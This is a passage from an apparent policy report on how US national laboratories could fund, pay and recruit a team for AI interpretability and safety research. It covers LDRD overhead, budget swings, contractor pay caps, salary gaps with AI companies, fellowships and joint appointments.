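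At these rates, a laboratory that raises a salary offer to compete with a company has to find about $26,000 in project money from the sponsor for every extra $10,000 of salary.

Overhead rates can also change during the year. Berkeley Lab sets each research organisation's rate to break even, according to its *Organization Burden* (2023). A revised rate applies back to the start of the fiscal year, so a team could learn in June that its work since October had cost more than it thought.

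Junior researchers can be much cheaper. Berkeley Lab exempts training fellowships from several layers of overhead, including general administration, site support and the LDRD charge, if each fellow has a mentor and spends no more than five years at one level of training. A team with three or four fellows would cost noticeably less than the figures in the table, but it would need senior people with time to supervise them.

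Overhead covers some necessary costs, such as offices, lawyers and security guards, which AI companies pay too. But a company's alignment researchers don't have to include those costs in the price of their work and persuade a sponsor to pay it.

### Laboratory-directed research

Laboratories raise LDRD money through a percentage charge on their other work. The charge also applies to work for outside sponsors, according to the Department of Energy's finance handbook chapter *Laboratory, Plant and Site Directed Research and Development*. Congress caps the charge at 6% for most laboratories. The weapons laboratories must charge between 5% and 7%, which guarantees them a minimum that the open-science laboratories lack.

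The charge raised $872 million in fiscal 2023, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2023 DOE LDRD Report to Congress* (2024), and $986 million in fiscal 2024, according to the department's *FY 2024 DOE LDRD Report to Congress* (2026). In fiscal 2025 it raised $1.01 billion and paid for 2,648 projects, or about $380,000 each on average.

A dollar of LDRD money pays for more research than a dollar of other project money because laboratories may not add general and administrative overhead to it. In Fermilab's figures, the 18.75% and 1.4% charges appear to be for general administration and LDRD, respectively. Without them, a researcher on $185,000 would cost about $401,000 a year, and a team of twelve about $4.8 million. The last column below compares the team's cost with what each laboratory spent on LDRD in fiscal 2025.

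| Laboratory | LDRD rate | LDRD spending | Average project | Team's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne | 2.84% | $34.2 million | $179,000 | 14% |
| Berkeley | 2.43% | $29.3 million | $242,000 | 16% |
| Oak Ridge | 3.07% | $65.4 million | $301,000 | 7% |
| Livermore | 5.92% | $176.8 million | $716,000 | 3% |
| Los Alamos | 5.54% | $227.3 million | $513,000 | 2% |
| Sandia | 5.48% | $265.4 million | $495,000 | 2% |

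The three weapons laboratories spend two-thirds of all LDRD money, but secrecy makes open research hardest there. Any of them could pay for the whole team with 2% or 3% of its LDRD budget, whereas at Argonne or Berkeley the team would displace much of the research other scientists had hoped to do.

Argonne charges 2.84% for LDRD, less than half of the 6% the law allows, so it could legally raise the rate to about 3.24% and fund the team without cutting any other LDRD project. But every other sponsor at Argonne would then pay slightly more for the same work, and some would object to paying for a subject they hadn't asked for.

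Project size is a bigger obstacle. The average project doesn't cover even one full-time researcher at these rates, and the team would need the equivalent of about thirteen. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), the order that governs the programme, calls for projects that are "relatively small" and normally last no longer than 36 months, with a significant number proposed by individual researchers or small teams. The order doesn't forbid a twelve-person project, but the director would probably have to make it a priority of the whole laboratory.

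Several other rules in the order would affect the team:

- The research must be relevant to the missions of the Department or NNSA.
- LDRD can't add to the budget of a task that another sponsor already funds, so it couldn't fill a gap in a Genesis Mission project.
- A project can't depend on other money to reach its technical goals, with an exception for cooperative agreements with companies and similar arrangements.
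- The team can buy general-purpose equipment only if the project clearly needs it and the laboratory has none readily available.

The 36-month limit happens to match a three-year programme, but the job is less attractive to a replacement who joins at the end of the second year, with only one year of funding left.

### From idea to first spending

The order sets no dates for proposals, but laboratories typically hold one main LDRD competition a year, with proposals due in winter or spring so that new projects can start with the fiscal year on 1 October. A researcher with an idea in January might start spending nine months later. If she has the idea in May, after the deadline, she may have to wait about seventeen months, unless the laboratory keeps a reserve for late proposals.

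Programme calls can be slower, and the researcher has to wait for a suitable one. Even for the Genesis Mission, a presidential priority, about eight months passed between the executive order in November 2025 and the announcement of projects from its open call in July 2026. If all 297 of the first year's projects came from that call's roughly 5,000 proposals, about 6% succeeded, and the other teams spent weeks on unfunded proposals.

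The times in this table are rough estimates, apart from the eight months for Genesis.

| Route | Who has to agree | Idea to first spending | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to an existing project | Project leader and sponsor | Weeks | Until the project ends |
| LDRD | Laboratory management | 9 to 17 months | Up to 36 months |
| Programme call | Reviewers and a programme office | 8 to 18 months | Often three years |
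| Outside sponsor | The sponsor and the Department | 3 to 12 months | Set by the sponsor |
| Company team | The company's research leaders | Weeks | Until priorities change |

Funding for salaries doesn't include time on a supercomputer. Researchers who want a large allocation apply separately, through programmes such as INCITE, and a team could easily win one without the other. A company's research leaders can assign both people and processors in one meeting. A delay of nine months or more is a serious disadvantage in a field where a new model can make last year's experiments look dated. A laboratory could start most quickly by changing an existing project, for example by adding a study of AERIS's features to a weather project whose sponsor wants to know when to trust its forecasts.

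### Complaints about control and small budgets

A federal commission that reviewed the laboratories reported in 2015 that trust between them and the Department had eroded. It said the Department's micromanagement had reduced the laboratories' autonomy and recommended a stronger LDRD programme, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *The Effectiveness of Laboratory Directed Research and Development*.

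Congress and the Department have since loosened some of the rules. The defence act for fiscal 2016 gave the weapons laboratories their 5% minimum. A later act started a pilot that stopped those laboratories from spending LDRD money on general overhead, and the act for fiscal 2023 made that ban permanent. The largest change came with a new order on 5 August 2026. Before it, the Department had to agree to every LDRD project before work began. Under the order, the Department's site office approves a laboratory's overall plan at least every five years, and the laboratory picks the projects. This should save some weeks, but the order applies to a laboratory only once it is part of that laboratory's contract, and the yearly competition will probably still determine when most projects start.

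The changes do little to reduce the number of small budgets that fund a laboratory's work. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) divides the fiscal 2025 funding for Ames, one of the smallest laboratories, among eight budget lines totalling $49.5 million. The nuclear energy line was $184,000 and the vehicle technology line was $203,000. At Fermilab's rates, the first would cover less than half the annual cost of a researcher with a $185,000 salary. The White House proposed cutting both lines to zero for fiscal 2026, so anyone who charged time to them had reason to look for other work.

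Having several small budgets gives a team some protection. If it depends on four equal projects, each with an independent 80% chance of renewal, the chance of losing all four is less than 1 in 600. But the chance of keeping all four is only 41%, so the team will probably have to replace some funding or lose some people.

### The 2026 and 2027 budgets

The fiscal 2026 request treated the two groups of laboratories very differently:

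| Laboratory | Fiscal 2025 enacted | Fiscal 2026 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne | $888 million | $722 million | −19% |
| Berkeley | $992 million | $773 million | −22% |
| Oak Ridge | $2,097 million | $1,765 million | −16% |
| Livermore | $2,679 million | $2,932 million | +9% |
| Los Alamos | $4,933 million | $5,799 million | +18% |
| Sandia | $3,461 million | $3,512 million | +1% |

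Congress rejected the White House's proposed 14% cut to the Office of Science and gave it $8.4 billion, nearly 2% more than the year before. The office's computing research programme, the most natural sponsor for a machine learning team, rose by 9.8% to $1.12 billion. These figures come from a short news item on a vendor's website, *DOE Office of Science Locks In $8.4B with Computing Surge* (Klein, 2026), but Berkeley Lab's *Annual Financial Report* shows a similar rise. The lab's funding from the Department grew by about 2% in fiscal 2026, despite cuts in some programmes, and its new funding from all sources totalled $1.37 billion.

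A proposed cut can harm a team even if Congress rejects it. The President signed the act on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year and about eight months after the request. Until then, a manager at Argonne could not know whether the laboratory's budget would fall by a fifth, and would have had good reason to delay permanent job offers. A candidate with an offer from a company would be unlikely to wait.

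The same act also protected university partners. It ended the Department of Energy's recent changes to the overhead it pays on grants and restored the fiscal 2024 practice, according to a Department notice. That rule doesn't govern the laboratories' own overhead, but it helps university groups share projects with them.

In late November 2026, the laboratories were still relying on a stopgap law for their fiscal 2027 funding. Such laws usually continue existing work at the old funding level and prevent agencies from starting new programmes. LDRD is less exposed because laboratories collect it from work already under way, but it shrinks if that work shrinks. If Argonne's cost base fell by a fifth and its rate stayed the same, its LDRD budget would fall from $34 million to about $27 million.

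Genesis is the largest potential source of new money, and a $5.8 million team would take little more than 1% of what the Senate's draft allows for the program. But Genesis pays for AI that speeds up science, so a proposal to explain why a fusion-control model fails could qualify, while one to find out why a chatbot flatters its users probably wouldn't. Some of the extra money that the Department of Energy wants for 2027 is for security rather than research. In *Safeguards and Security*, the Department requests $202.5 million for security at the open-science laboratories, $12.5 million more than in 2026, partly to protect the Genesis platform and vet the people who use it.

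### Whether the system suits safety research

This system makes researchers justify their ideas to other scientists before spending public money, which can catch a weak experiment early, such as a steering test without a control. How well this works depends on the reviewers. The LDRD order allows review by internal peers or technical managers. At a laboratory with few interpretability specialists, a panel of physicists and HPC experts might prefer a proposal that uses all of Aurora to a better one that needs a single node.

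Once a project is funded, the team has a good deal of freedom because it has no product to ship. It can spend two years on a question that no customer is asking. Companies start teams faster but can also shut them down sooner. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, and it dissolved the team in May 2024. A 36-month LDRD project isn't guaranteed either, but it doesn't depend on a company's product plans.

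The worst loss is probably the team leader's time. She would be one of the few people able to judge whether a feature is real, yet she could easily spend a quarter of each year writing proposals and reporting to sponsors, which most companies would not ask of their best interpretability researcher.

A laboratory could limit the damage by starting small. Four researchers on LDRD would cost about $1.6 million a year, less than 5% of Argonne's LDRD budget. If the laboratory gave them a single charge code and an experienced administrator, they could work full time on one question for a year or more. They could then use their results to compete for programme money for the other eight. Those later projects would need separate goals, since LDRD can't supplement them. The leader should begin writing the proposals by the middle of the second year to secure the money before the first project ends.

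## What a laboratory can offer in pay

In May 2026, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory advertised a permanent machine learning post at up to $222,564 a year (*Research Scientist*, 2026). The AI company Anthropic was advertising at least $350,000 for an interpretability scientist (*Research Scientist, Interpretability*). Salary surveys and project budgets limit Livermore's offer more than the legal cap on the pay the government will reimburse, which is much higher than Livermore's figure.

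### Federal salaries

Civil service pay limits cover staff at the National Energy Technology Laboratory and the federal officials who oversee the other laboratories. Most of these employees are on the General Schedule, a scale with 15 grades and extra pay for expensive areas. Some senior and specialist posts have higher ceilings. The approximate limits on salary in 2026 were:

| Federal post | Highest salary |
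|---|---|
| General Schedule | $197,200 |
| Senior scientist or executive, at an agency with an approved appraisal system | $228,000 |
| Critical post that needs exceptional expertise, with special permission | $253,100 |

Other special authorities mostly speed up hiring or let an agency start a recruit higher on the scale.

*The Pentagon Needs AI Talent*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, illustrates the pay gap with a fictional data science graduate who wants to work at the Pentagon. The government offers her $55,000, and a mid-tier technology company offers $145,000 plus shares. The paper also cites interviews by the research organisation RAND, in which one recruiter said their company paid software engineers more than any senior federal employee could legally earn.

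Livermore's maximum is about $25,000 above the General Schedule limit, so employing researchers through a contractor lets a laboratory pay more. This advantage is small compared with the difference in pay between Livermore and Anthropic.

### The contractor compensation cap

The government limits how much it will reimburse a contractor for one employee's yearly compensation. The limit was $671,000 in 2025, according to the White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014*. Congress set the limit at $487,000 in a 2013 budget law, and it rises each year with a national index of employment costs.

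The government does not appear to have published a figure for 2026. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) has usually announced the cap in December, but the list of audit memos in DCAA's *MRDS* still had no announcement for 2026 in May. Shire and Buchanan (2026), in *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026*, applied the usual formula, using the index for September 2025 and September 2024:

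$671,000 × 172.905 ÷ 167.0 ≈ $695,000

They are consultants, so this is an estimate, but the method is the one the government uses.

A contractor may pay more than the cap if it covers the excess itself. If it paid a researcher $800,000 in 2026, the government would reimburse at most about $695,000, and the contractor would pay the other $105,000. Salary, bonuses and deferred pay all count towards the cap, so moving money into a bonus wouldn't increase the reimbursement.

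An agency head can make narrow exceptions for scientists, engineers and other specialists if the agency would otherwise lose access to essential skills. The White House budget office must report any exceptions to Congress. A leading alignment researcher might qualify, but a laboratory would need a strong case to ask the Secretary of Energy to make an exception for one person.

Which version of the cap applies depends on when the government awarded the laboratory's contract. The current cap covers every employee, but only on contracts awarded since 24 June 2014. By GAO's list, those include the contracts for Sandia (2017) and Los Alamos (2018) but not Livermore (2007). The contracts for Argonne (2006), Berkeley (2005) and Oak Ridge (2000) are older still, going by their contract numbers.

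An earlier cap covered only the five highest-paid managers at each contractor, according to a 2000 letter from the Department of Energy. It excluded health benefits and employers' payments into traditional pensions. In 2006, a year before Livermore's contract, the limit for these managers was $546,689 (Fischetti, 2006). If the earlier cap still applies at Livermore or the open-science laboratories, researchers outside senior management would have no cap on their pay.

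But the Department has since extended some of these contracts, and the extensions may have added the newer rule. A laboratory would have to check its current contract to know which rule applies. Livermore's contract was due to end in 2026, and any newly awarded contract would be subject to the cap that covers all employees.

### Salary surveys and the Compensation Increase Plan

The government reimburses pay below the cap only if it is reasonable. Federal purchasing rules define reasonable pay as comparable to pay in the labour market where the contractor competes for staff. Officials look at companies of similar size, in the same industry and area, that do similar work outside government.

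The Department doesn't normally have to approve each employee's pay, according to *Subpart 970.31—Contract Cost Principles and Procedures*. A laboratory can therefore make an ordinary job offer without waiting for the Department, as long as the salary fits its approved pay system.

Raises depend on a yearly Compensation Increase Plan. The laboratory matches its jobs with similar ones in approved salary surveys, compares the pay and proposes a budget for increases. At NNSA sites, a proposal that stays within the survey's projected increase needs only a short plan. A larger proposal needs NNSA's approval and supporting evidence, such as high attrition or critical jobs that are hard to fill.

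Open-science laboratories use these plans too. *Approval Procedures for Fiscal Year (FY) 2025* (Gonzalez, 2024) went to the Office of Science and several other parts of the Department. Officials were to expect raises of about 3.8%, the average that a national survey projected for every category of employee. They also had to check that the laboratory could afford the higher salaries in later years.

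The 3.8% is a budget for a whole group of staff, so some people can get more and others less. If Argonne's 3,994 employees earned an average of $120,000, the budget for raises would be about $18.2 million. Giving twelve researchers an extra $50,000 each would cost $600,000, or about 3% of that budget. A small AI team could get large raises within the ordinary budget, although colleagues who got less might resent it. Gonzalez also describes a separate adjustment fund, which can pay for raises to keep people in particular kinds of job.

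Justifying those raises with survey data would be harder. Suppose a survey covers 20 employers of machine learning scientists, of which 18 pay $200,000 and two, both AI companies, pay $500,000. The median is $200,000. The Department allows laboratories to aim above the median for jobs they have classified as critical skills, but the 75th percentile is also $200,000. A laboratory paying that amount would look competitive in the survey but lose every candidate who had an offer from one of the two AI companies and cared mainly about money.

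The laboratory could ask for a pay survey of only the companies that hire interpretability researchers. It would have a good argument, because it competes with those companies for staff. Officials might object that an AI company is nothing like a national laboratory in size or industry, or that the survey covers too few jobs to be reliable. Their decision would affect the team's salaries far more than a change in the cap.

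Gonzalez points out that, under the purchasing rules, attrition and rejected offers are not evidence that higher pay is reasonable, though managers may consider them when judging what a programme needs. If four members of a twelve-person team left for AI companies, the laboratory would still need market data to justify paying their replacements more.

### What contractors told GAO

All six contractors in GAO's audit reported trouble competing on pay. A representative of one said it could match base salaries but not total pay, because private companies also offer bonuses and stock options.

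That is believable for much of a weapons laboratory's workforce. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory offered $138,480 for its postdoc in AI and simulation, close to the $145,000 in ARI's example of an ordinary technology company. Livermore is further behind than those figures suggest, because the postdoc needs a doctorate and ARI's fictional graduate has only a bachelor's degree, but the gap is small enough that a candidate could still choose Livermore. For interpretability researchers, even the base salaries are far apart.

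Laboratories can offer some bonuses and benefits, but these can't grow in value as a company's shares can. Two NNSA sites had used sign-on and retention bonuses or were considering them, and Gonzalez allows officials to approve both kinds at other laboratories. One contractor thought student loan repayment and similar benefits had helped it hire about 1,300 people in fiscal 2022.

One of the three contractors that complained about NNSA's approval process said decisions on changes to pay and benefits could take three to six months. NNSA officials said they aimed to decide within 60 days of the official request, which can come after long discussions of a draft, so both accounts could be true. GAO couldn't check how long reviews took because NNSA didn't formally track them, and GAO recommended that it start.

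The office that handles these requests was understaffed and processed 39 of them in fiscal 2022. Nine other officials or offices may have to review or approve a request. After an internal review in 2022, NNSA examined the surveys it used for raises and dropped some requirements for studies of benefits, which may have reduced the work.

The requests are generally for changes that affect a site's whole workforce, such as a new type of leave, so the three to six months is not the time it takes to approve one job offer. That wait would matter if the laboratory wanted a new bonus scheme for AI researchers, and the best time to ask for one would be while the team was waiting for its LDRD decision.

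### Advertised salaries

Anthropic's advertisement for a *Research Scientist, Interpretability* gave a lower pay range in January 2026 than in March. The company was still advertising the higher range on a San Francisco job board in June. Its other research advertisements from January include one for a *Research Manager, Interpretability*, which invited expressions of interest but had no opening at the time, and one for a post for which Anthropic wanted some familiarity with AI safety.

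| Post | Date | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Livermore, postdoc in AI and simulation | October 2025 | $138,480 |
| Livermore, machine learning scientist, lower grade | May 2026 | $146,340–$185,544 |
| Livermore, machine learning scientist, higher grade | May 2026 | $175,530–$222,564 |
| Anthropic, researcher with some AI safety knowledge | January 2026 | $315,000–$340,000 |
| Anthropic, interpretability manager | January 2026 | $340,000–$425,000 |
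| Anthropic, interpretability scientist | January 2026 | $315,000–$560,000 |
| Anthropic, interpretability scientist | March 2026 | $350,000–$850,000 |

The top of Livermore's pay range is about 64% of the bottom of Anthropic's March range, a difference of $127,436 a year, not counting shares. If taxes took 45% of the extra income, the difference in take-home pay would be about $70,000 a year. A postdoc at Livermore would earn about 40% of Anthropic's minimum.

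Anthropic described its January figures as base pay, with equity and benefits on top. The March advertisement called the new figures a compensation range, which might include more than base pay. Livermore's maximum is 71% of the January minimum of $315,000.

The two jobs differ in their work and requirements. Livermore's job was in computer vision and required someone who could get a Q clearance, and its higher grade called for a doctorate and experience leading technical teams. Anthropic asked for a strong research record and some work on interpretability, but would accept a bachelor's degree. Livermore might pay a rare interpretability specialist more than it advertised for this post. But both employers are in the San Francisco Bay Area, so differences in living costs explain little of the pay gap.

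The gap could also widen after someone joins a laboratory. A researcher who started on $185,000 and received a 3.8% raise each year would earn about $207,000 after three years. Anthropic's advertised minimum rose by 11% between January and March, although the change in wording may account for some of that. Raises that lag behind the market would help explain the departures from Sandia after three to seven years.

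### Why laboratories don't offer more

Livermore's $222,564 is about a third of the 2025 cap of $671,000. The cap would constrain only a laboratory that tried to match the upper part of Anthropic's pay range or the value of Anthropic's shares.

A laboratory that offered $350,000 would have to show that this was a market salary and then fund it. At the benefits and overhead rates used earlier, raising every salary on the twelve-person team from $185,000 to $350,000 would increase the yearly cost from $5.8 million to about $11 million, which would be enough to employ 22 researchers at the lower salary.

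But a laboratory could keep its HPC staff on their current salaries and save the higher pay for people who can tell whether a feature is real. Paying three of them $350,000 each and nine other researchers $185,000 each would bring the budget to about $7.1 million a year, 22% more than the original.

That would be a sensible use of the money if the three were good enough to keep the other nine from wasting time on misleading results. It could still be unpopular, because the three might earn more than their managers, and a physicist of the same age and reputation might reasonably ask why she was paid so much less. Laboratory leaders would have to defend the decision to their staff as well as to the government.

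A university or company that runs a laboratory could also supplement salaries from its own funds, because the cap and the test of reasonableness limit only what the government reimburses. Paying three researchers an extra $130,000 each would cost $390,000 a year before benefits. The contractor would need a reason to spend that on a government laboratory, and it would have to keep the money separate from the costs it charged to the government.

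### Shares, pensions and job security

Anthropic's job advertisements don't give the value of the shares that come with each job, so any comparison of total pay has to assume one. The table below assumes a grant worth $800,000 on paper, which the researcher earns in equal parts over four years. It also assumes that Livermore contributes 10% of salary to her retirement account and Anthropic 4%. These percentages are illustrative and don't come from either employer.

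| Yearly value | Livermore | Anthropic, shares worth nothing | Anthropic, shares at half value | Anthropic, shares at full value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $222,564 | $350,000 | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Retirement contribution | $22,256 | $14,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| Shares | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $244,820 | $364,000 | $464,000 | $564,000 |

Livermore's package is worth 67% of Anthropic's if Anthropic's shares end up worthless, 53% if they are worth half their paper value, and 43% if they are worth all of it. If Anthropic's advertised compensation range from March already includes shares, 67% is the closest of the three figures.

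A cautious person could reasonably value shares in a private company at half their paper value. Employees can usually sell them only when the company arranges it, which leaves much of their wealth dependent on the same business as their salary. But the shares could also rise to several times their original value, and some researchers change jobs for that chance. Anthropic also offers to match some donations of shares, which may appeal to the public-spirited researchers a laboratory hopes to attract.

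A traditional pension can be worth more than it first appears. Suppose a laboratory's plan pays 2% of final salary for each year of service, starting at 65 and rising with prices. A 30-year-old who works there for three years and leaves on $200,000 would earn a pension of $12,000 a year. If each dollar of yearly pension is worth $15 at retirement, and she discounts the future at 3% a year after inflation, it is worth this much today:

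$12,000 × 15 ÷ 1.03³⁵ ≈ $64,000

That comes to about $21,000 for each year she worked, or roughly a tenth of her salary. But pension plans often require five years' service before an employee is entitled to the part the employer funds, so someone who left after a three-year project could lose it. Livermore's advertisement lists a 401(k), a retirement savings account, so the table above is a better guide to its offer. The same pension would be worth considerably more to a researcher in her fifties, because she would receive it sooner.

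In money terms, greater job security at a laboratory makes up for only a small part of the salary gap. Suppose a researcher at Anthropic has a 15% chance of losing her job each year, a researcher at Livermore has a 5% chance, and either would need four months to find another. At the salaries in the table, the expected loss of pay is about $17,500 a year at Anthropic and $3,700 at Livermore. The difference of nearly $14,000 is about a ninth of the salary gap.

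Even if the Anthropic researcher lost her job every year and spent four months out of work each time, she would earn about $233,000 a year, more than Livermore's maximum. Few people would want to live like that, and this calculation may understate how much a researcher with a mortgage and small children values a steady income. Uncertain project funding could also make the laboratory post less secure than the 5% figure implies.

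Journalists have reported offers from AI companies worth many millions of dollars, which no plausible pay reform would let a laboratory match. These offers generally go to a few famous researchers or executives, and the totals often include several years of shares. They are not typical of interpretability jobs, where even the top of Anthropic's advertised range is below $1 million a year. A laboratory has a better chance with researchers who would otherwise earn near the bottom of that range or work at a university.

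### A retention bonus

For those researchers, a retention bonus may be the most useful addition to salary. If Livermore promised $90,000 to each person who stayed for three years, the bonus would add $30,000 a year and raise maximum pay from $222,564 to about $252,600, or 72% of Anthropic's minimum. If nine of the original twelve stayed, the bonuses would cost $810,000 before any benefits or overhead.

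The laboratory could pay a third of the bonus after each of the second, third and fourth years, so that the whole team wouldn't have a reason to leave on the same day. At a laboratory under Gonzalez's rules, bonuses that continue beyond one fiscal year must meet the Department's criteria for variable pay. Officials there can approve a one-year sign-on bonus more simply, but a researcher could take it and leave long before the project ended.

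## Recruiting through fellowships, joint appointments and leave

Laboratories first meet many of their researchers as students or postdocs, and share others with universities through joint appointments. Recruiting in these ways costs less than bidding against Anthropic for an experienced researcher, but AI companies recruit at the same universities.

The table gives the usual terms. The figures for interns and postdocs are approximate, and each laboratory sets some of its own conditions.

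| Route | Who can apply | Length | Pay | People a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate internship | Undergraduates and recent graduates | 10 weeks in summer or 16 in term | About $650 a week | About 1,000 |
| Computational Science Graduate Fellowship | Final-year undergraduates and first-year graduate students | Up to four years, including three months at a laboratory | $45,000 a year plus tuition | 29 in 2026 |
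| Named postdoctoral fellowship | People with recent doctorates | Two or three years | Often above ordinary postdoc pay | A few at each laboratory |
| Joint appointment | Professors and laboratory scientists | Depends on the agreement | Both employers contribute | Varies widely |

### Interns and graduate fellows

The Department's main undergraduate programme, Science Undergraduate Laboratory Internships, takes US citizens and permanent residents. In a ten-week internship, a student could test whether one feature in a language model responds to flattery, though a supervisor would probably have to design the test. The laboratory sees how the student works before offering her a longer position. Some interns stay, as Bhavya Kailkhura did at Livermore, but a search found no current figure for the share who do.

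The Computational Science Graduate Fellowship is for doctoral students who use high-performance computing in their research. The Krell Institute, which manages the fellowship, says the same citizenship rule applies. The Department of Energy says that fellows spend three months at one of 22 laboratories or other sites, and that more than 560 people have completed the programme.

The Department of Energy's Computational Science Graduate Fellowship has few places. The department chose 29 fellows at 18 universities in June 2026 and 30 fellows the year before. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *DOE CSGF Strengthens Diversity With 2023-2024 Class* (2023) reported a record 39. About 5% of applicants succeeded in 2020, according to insideHPC's *Class of 26 joins DOE Computational Science Graduate Fellowship* (2020).

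By then, nearly a quarter of former fellows had worked at one of the Department's facilities. At that rate, about seven people from the 2026 class would eventually do so, spread across the Department's laboratories and the fields of computational science. The figure counts anyone who ever worked at a facility, so some of the seven would later leave.

Industry was already the most common employer of former fellows in 2017, followed by academia, according to alumni figures from the Department of Energy (2017). This is consistent with the Department's goals for the programme, which include building a community of computational scientists across universities, federal laboratories and business.

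The fellowship is an expensive way to hire laboratory staff, though. Four years of stipends cost $180,000 per fellow. If one fellow in four ever works at a facility, the stipends come to about $720,000 per recruit, before tuition. This figure excludes the value of the other fellows, some of whom keep working with the laboratories from outside. The Department's advisory committee on scientific computing found that such contact was more common than early-career jobs at the laboratories (ASCAC 2011).

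These outcomes mostly predate the present demand for AI researchers. Stanford's *AI Index Report* found that companies and universities each hired about 41% of new AI PhDs in 2011. By 2022, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), companies hired 70.7% and universities 20%, leaving less than a tenth for all other employers. The share of fellows who choose a laboratory may well have fallen too.

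A fellow chosen in 2026 will probably finish her doctorate around 2030, too late to help start a team now. A laboratory that wants to hire soon should look at fellows in their last year, especially those who spent their three months at that laboratory.

### Postdocs who choose their own topic

Several laboratories offer postdoctoral fellowships named after famous scientists. Livermore has the Lawrence Fellowship, Argonne the Maria Goeppert Mayer Fellowship and Berkeley Lab the Luis W. Alvarez Fellowship, which is for computing. Applicants generally need a doctorate from the past three to five years.

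The main attraction of these fellowships is the freedom to choose a research topic. An ordinary postdoc joins a project that someone else designed, as in Livermore's post connecting AI models to simulations. A Lawrence Fellow proposes her own research, so she could study deception in language models without first persuading a programme office to fund it. She would still need colleagues who could spot wrong results, and Livermore has only a few people who have studied model internals.

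A laboratory could use these fellowships to attract two or three of the twelve researchers. It should decide by the end of the second year whether it can offer them permanent posts, because companies will be making them offers then.

### How a joint appointment works

Joint appointments bring in people who are already established. One institution, the home employer, normally pays the person's full salary and benefits and bills the other for its share. If a University of Chicago professor earns $220,000 and spends a quarter of her time at Argonne, Argonne would reimburse the university for $55,000 of salary and a quarter of her benefits, then add its own overhead.

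Four such professors cost about as much as one full-time researcher on the same salary. They would be poor value for running experiments, which requires someone there every day. But each could spend about a day a week checking results and might bring doctoral students to do the rest of the work. This arrangement suits a laboratory that has plenty of engineers but few people who can judge whether a feature is real.

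The legal arrangement differs between laboratories:

- **Berkeley.** The University of California runs the laboratory, so a Berkeley professor who works there has the same employer for both jobs.
- **Argonne.** The contractor, UChicago Argonne, is a separate company that the University of Chicago set up, so the two need an agreement.
- **Oak Ridge.** The contractor, UT-Battelle, is a partnership between the University of Tennessee and Battelle, and it too is legally separate from the university.

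A joint appointment agreement sets out how much time a professor works for the university and for the laboratory. She can't charge the same hours to both, and she may prefer to do most of her laboratory work in summer, when many universities don't pay a salary.

Patents are harder to divide because both employers may have a claim. Universities and non-profit contractors can usually keep the rights to inventions they make with federal money, while the government gets a free licence. Agreements usually assign ownership to the employer whose time and equipment produced the invention, or to both if both contributed.

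The wording of these contracts matters. A Stanford researcher had agreed to assign future inventions to the university, but while visiting a company to learn a technique, he signed a form that assigned them to the company immediately. The courts upheld the company's claim in a case that reached the Supreme Court in 2011. An interpretability researcher is more likely to produce papers and free software than patents, but she should still read both contracts before signing the second.

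More than 400 university and philanthropy leaders met with the Department of Energy in February 2026 to discuss the Genesis Mission. According to the Department's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026), participants complained about slow contracts and disputes over intellectual property, and said that tenure committees reward individual achievement more than teamwork. An assistant professor who spends a quarter of her time on Argonne's experiments could therefore damage her chance of tenure.

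If Argonne lost the project that paid for a quarter of her time, the university would still employ her but would have to find the money or give her more teaching. A scientist whose home employer is the laboratory is in a weaker position, because if the university withdrew, she would need a new charge code for the hours it had covered and could end up working part-time. After the proposed cuts of 2026, a candidate with a choice would be sensible to keep her tenured post and make the university her home employer.

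Michael Mahoney has successfully combined a statistics professorship at Berkeley with leading a machine learning group at Berkeley Lab. He and Charles Martin developed a way to estimate how well a neural network has been trained by analysing its parameters, without test data. The method is close to interpretability research and works on open-weight models. Mahoney has also held a part-time post at Amazon, so even a successful joint appointment may give a laboratory only a third of someone's attention.

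The Berkeley and Argonne labs already have hundreds of joint faculty and could easily add a few more. Livermore has very few and would probably have to set up joint appointments with a particular university department.

### What universities and companies asked for

In July 2026, the Department of Energy published its summary of the roughly 270 responses on the Genesis workforce. Staff used AI tools and their own judgement to condense about 1,100 pages, and called the result a fast analysis. For the question about attracting undergraduates, software sorted over 1,700 entries into 44 categories by matching similar wording. The summary's percentages are therefore rough, but the requests from named institutions are useful.

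Universities suggested joint appointments and staff exchanges, as well as measures for doctoral students and new graduates. The University of Virginia proposed that doctoral students have one adviser in a science and another in AI, and that they be required to spend time at a laboratory or company. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign asked for temporary jobs that new graduates could hold until they moved into a permanent post.

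To address the loss of trainees, the University of Maine suggested paying for students' education if they agreed to work afterwards at a national laboratory or elsewhere in the public sector. A similar federal scheme already exists for cybersecurity. The obligation would guarantee a laboratory some years of work, but it could put off the strongest students, who can usually find funding that doesn't require them to take a particular job.

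Companies offered internships, computing and equipment, and some made requests of their own:

- Cosmic Labs Technologies proposed fellowships that companies would fund, with students working at a laboratory for three to six months.
- Palantir, along with several universities, wanted the Department to fund every stage of training, including paid internships at laboratories and companies.
- Princeton Satellite Systems wanted companies to start and direct research that laboratories would carry out under subcontract.

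Many of these ideas would train people for companies at least as well as for laboratories. In about 65% of responses about undergraduates, the respondent thought clear career prospects would attract these students, and companies can offer those prospects too.

Few of the proposals concern AI safety as a research subject. The MIT Plasma Science and Fusion Center wanted students to learn about AI safety in systems where failures are dangerous, such as reactors. A group representing the National Science Foundation's AI institutes came closer by distinguishing the use of AI for science from the scientific study of AI itself, which includes interpretability. Most of the consultation was about using AI for science.

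The University of Arizona and Georgia Tech warned that mentors and placements, not classroom seats, limit how many people can be trained. A new safety team would reach that limit quickly. If three of its members could judge interpretability results and each supervised two students, the team could take six students at a time, and those three would have less time for their own research.

### Professors leaving for AI companies

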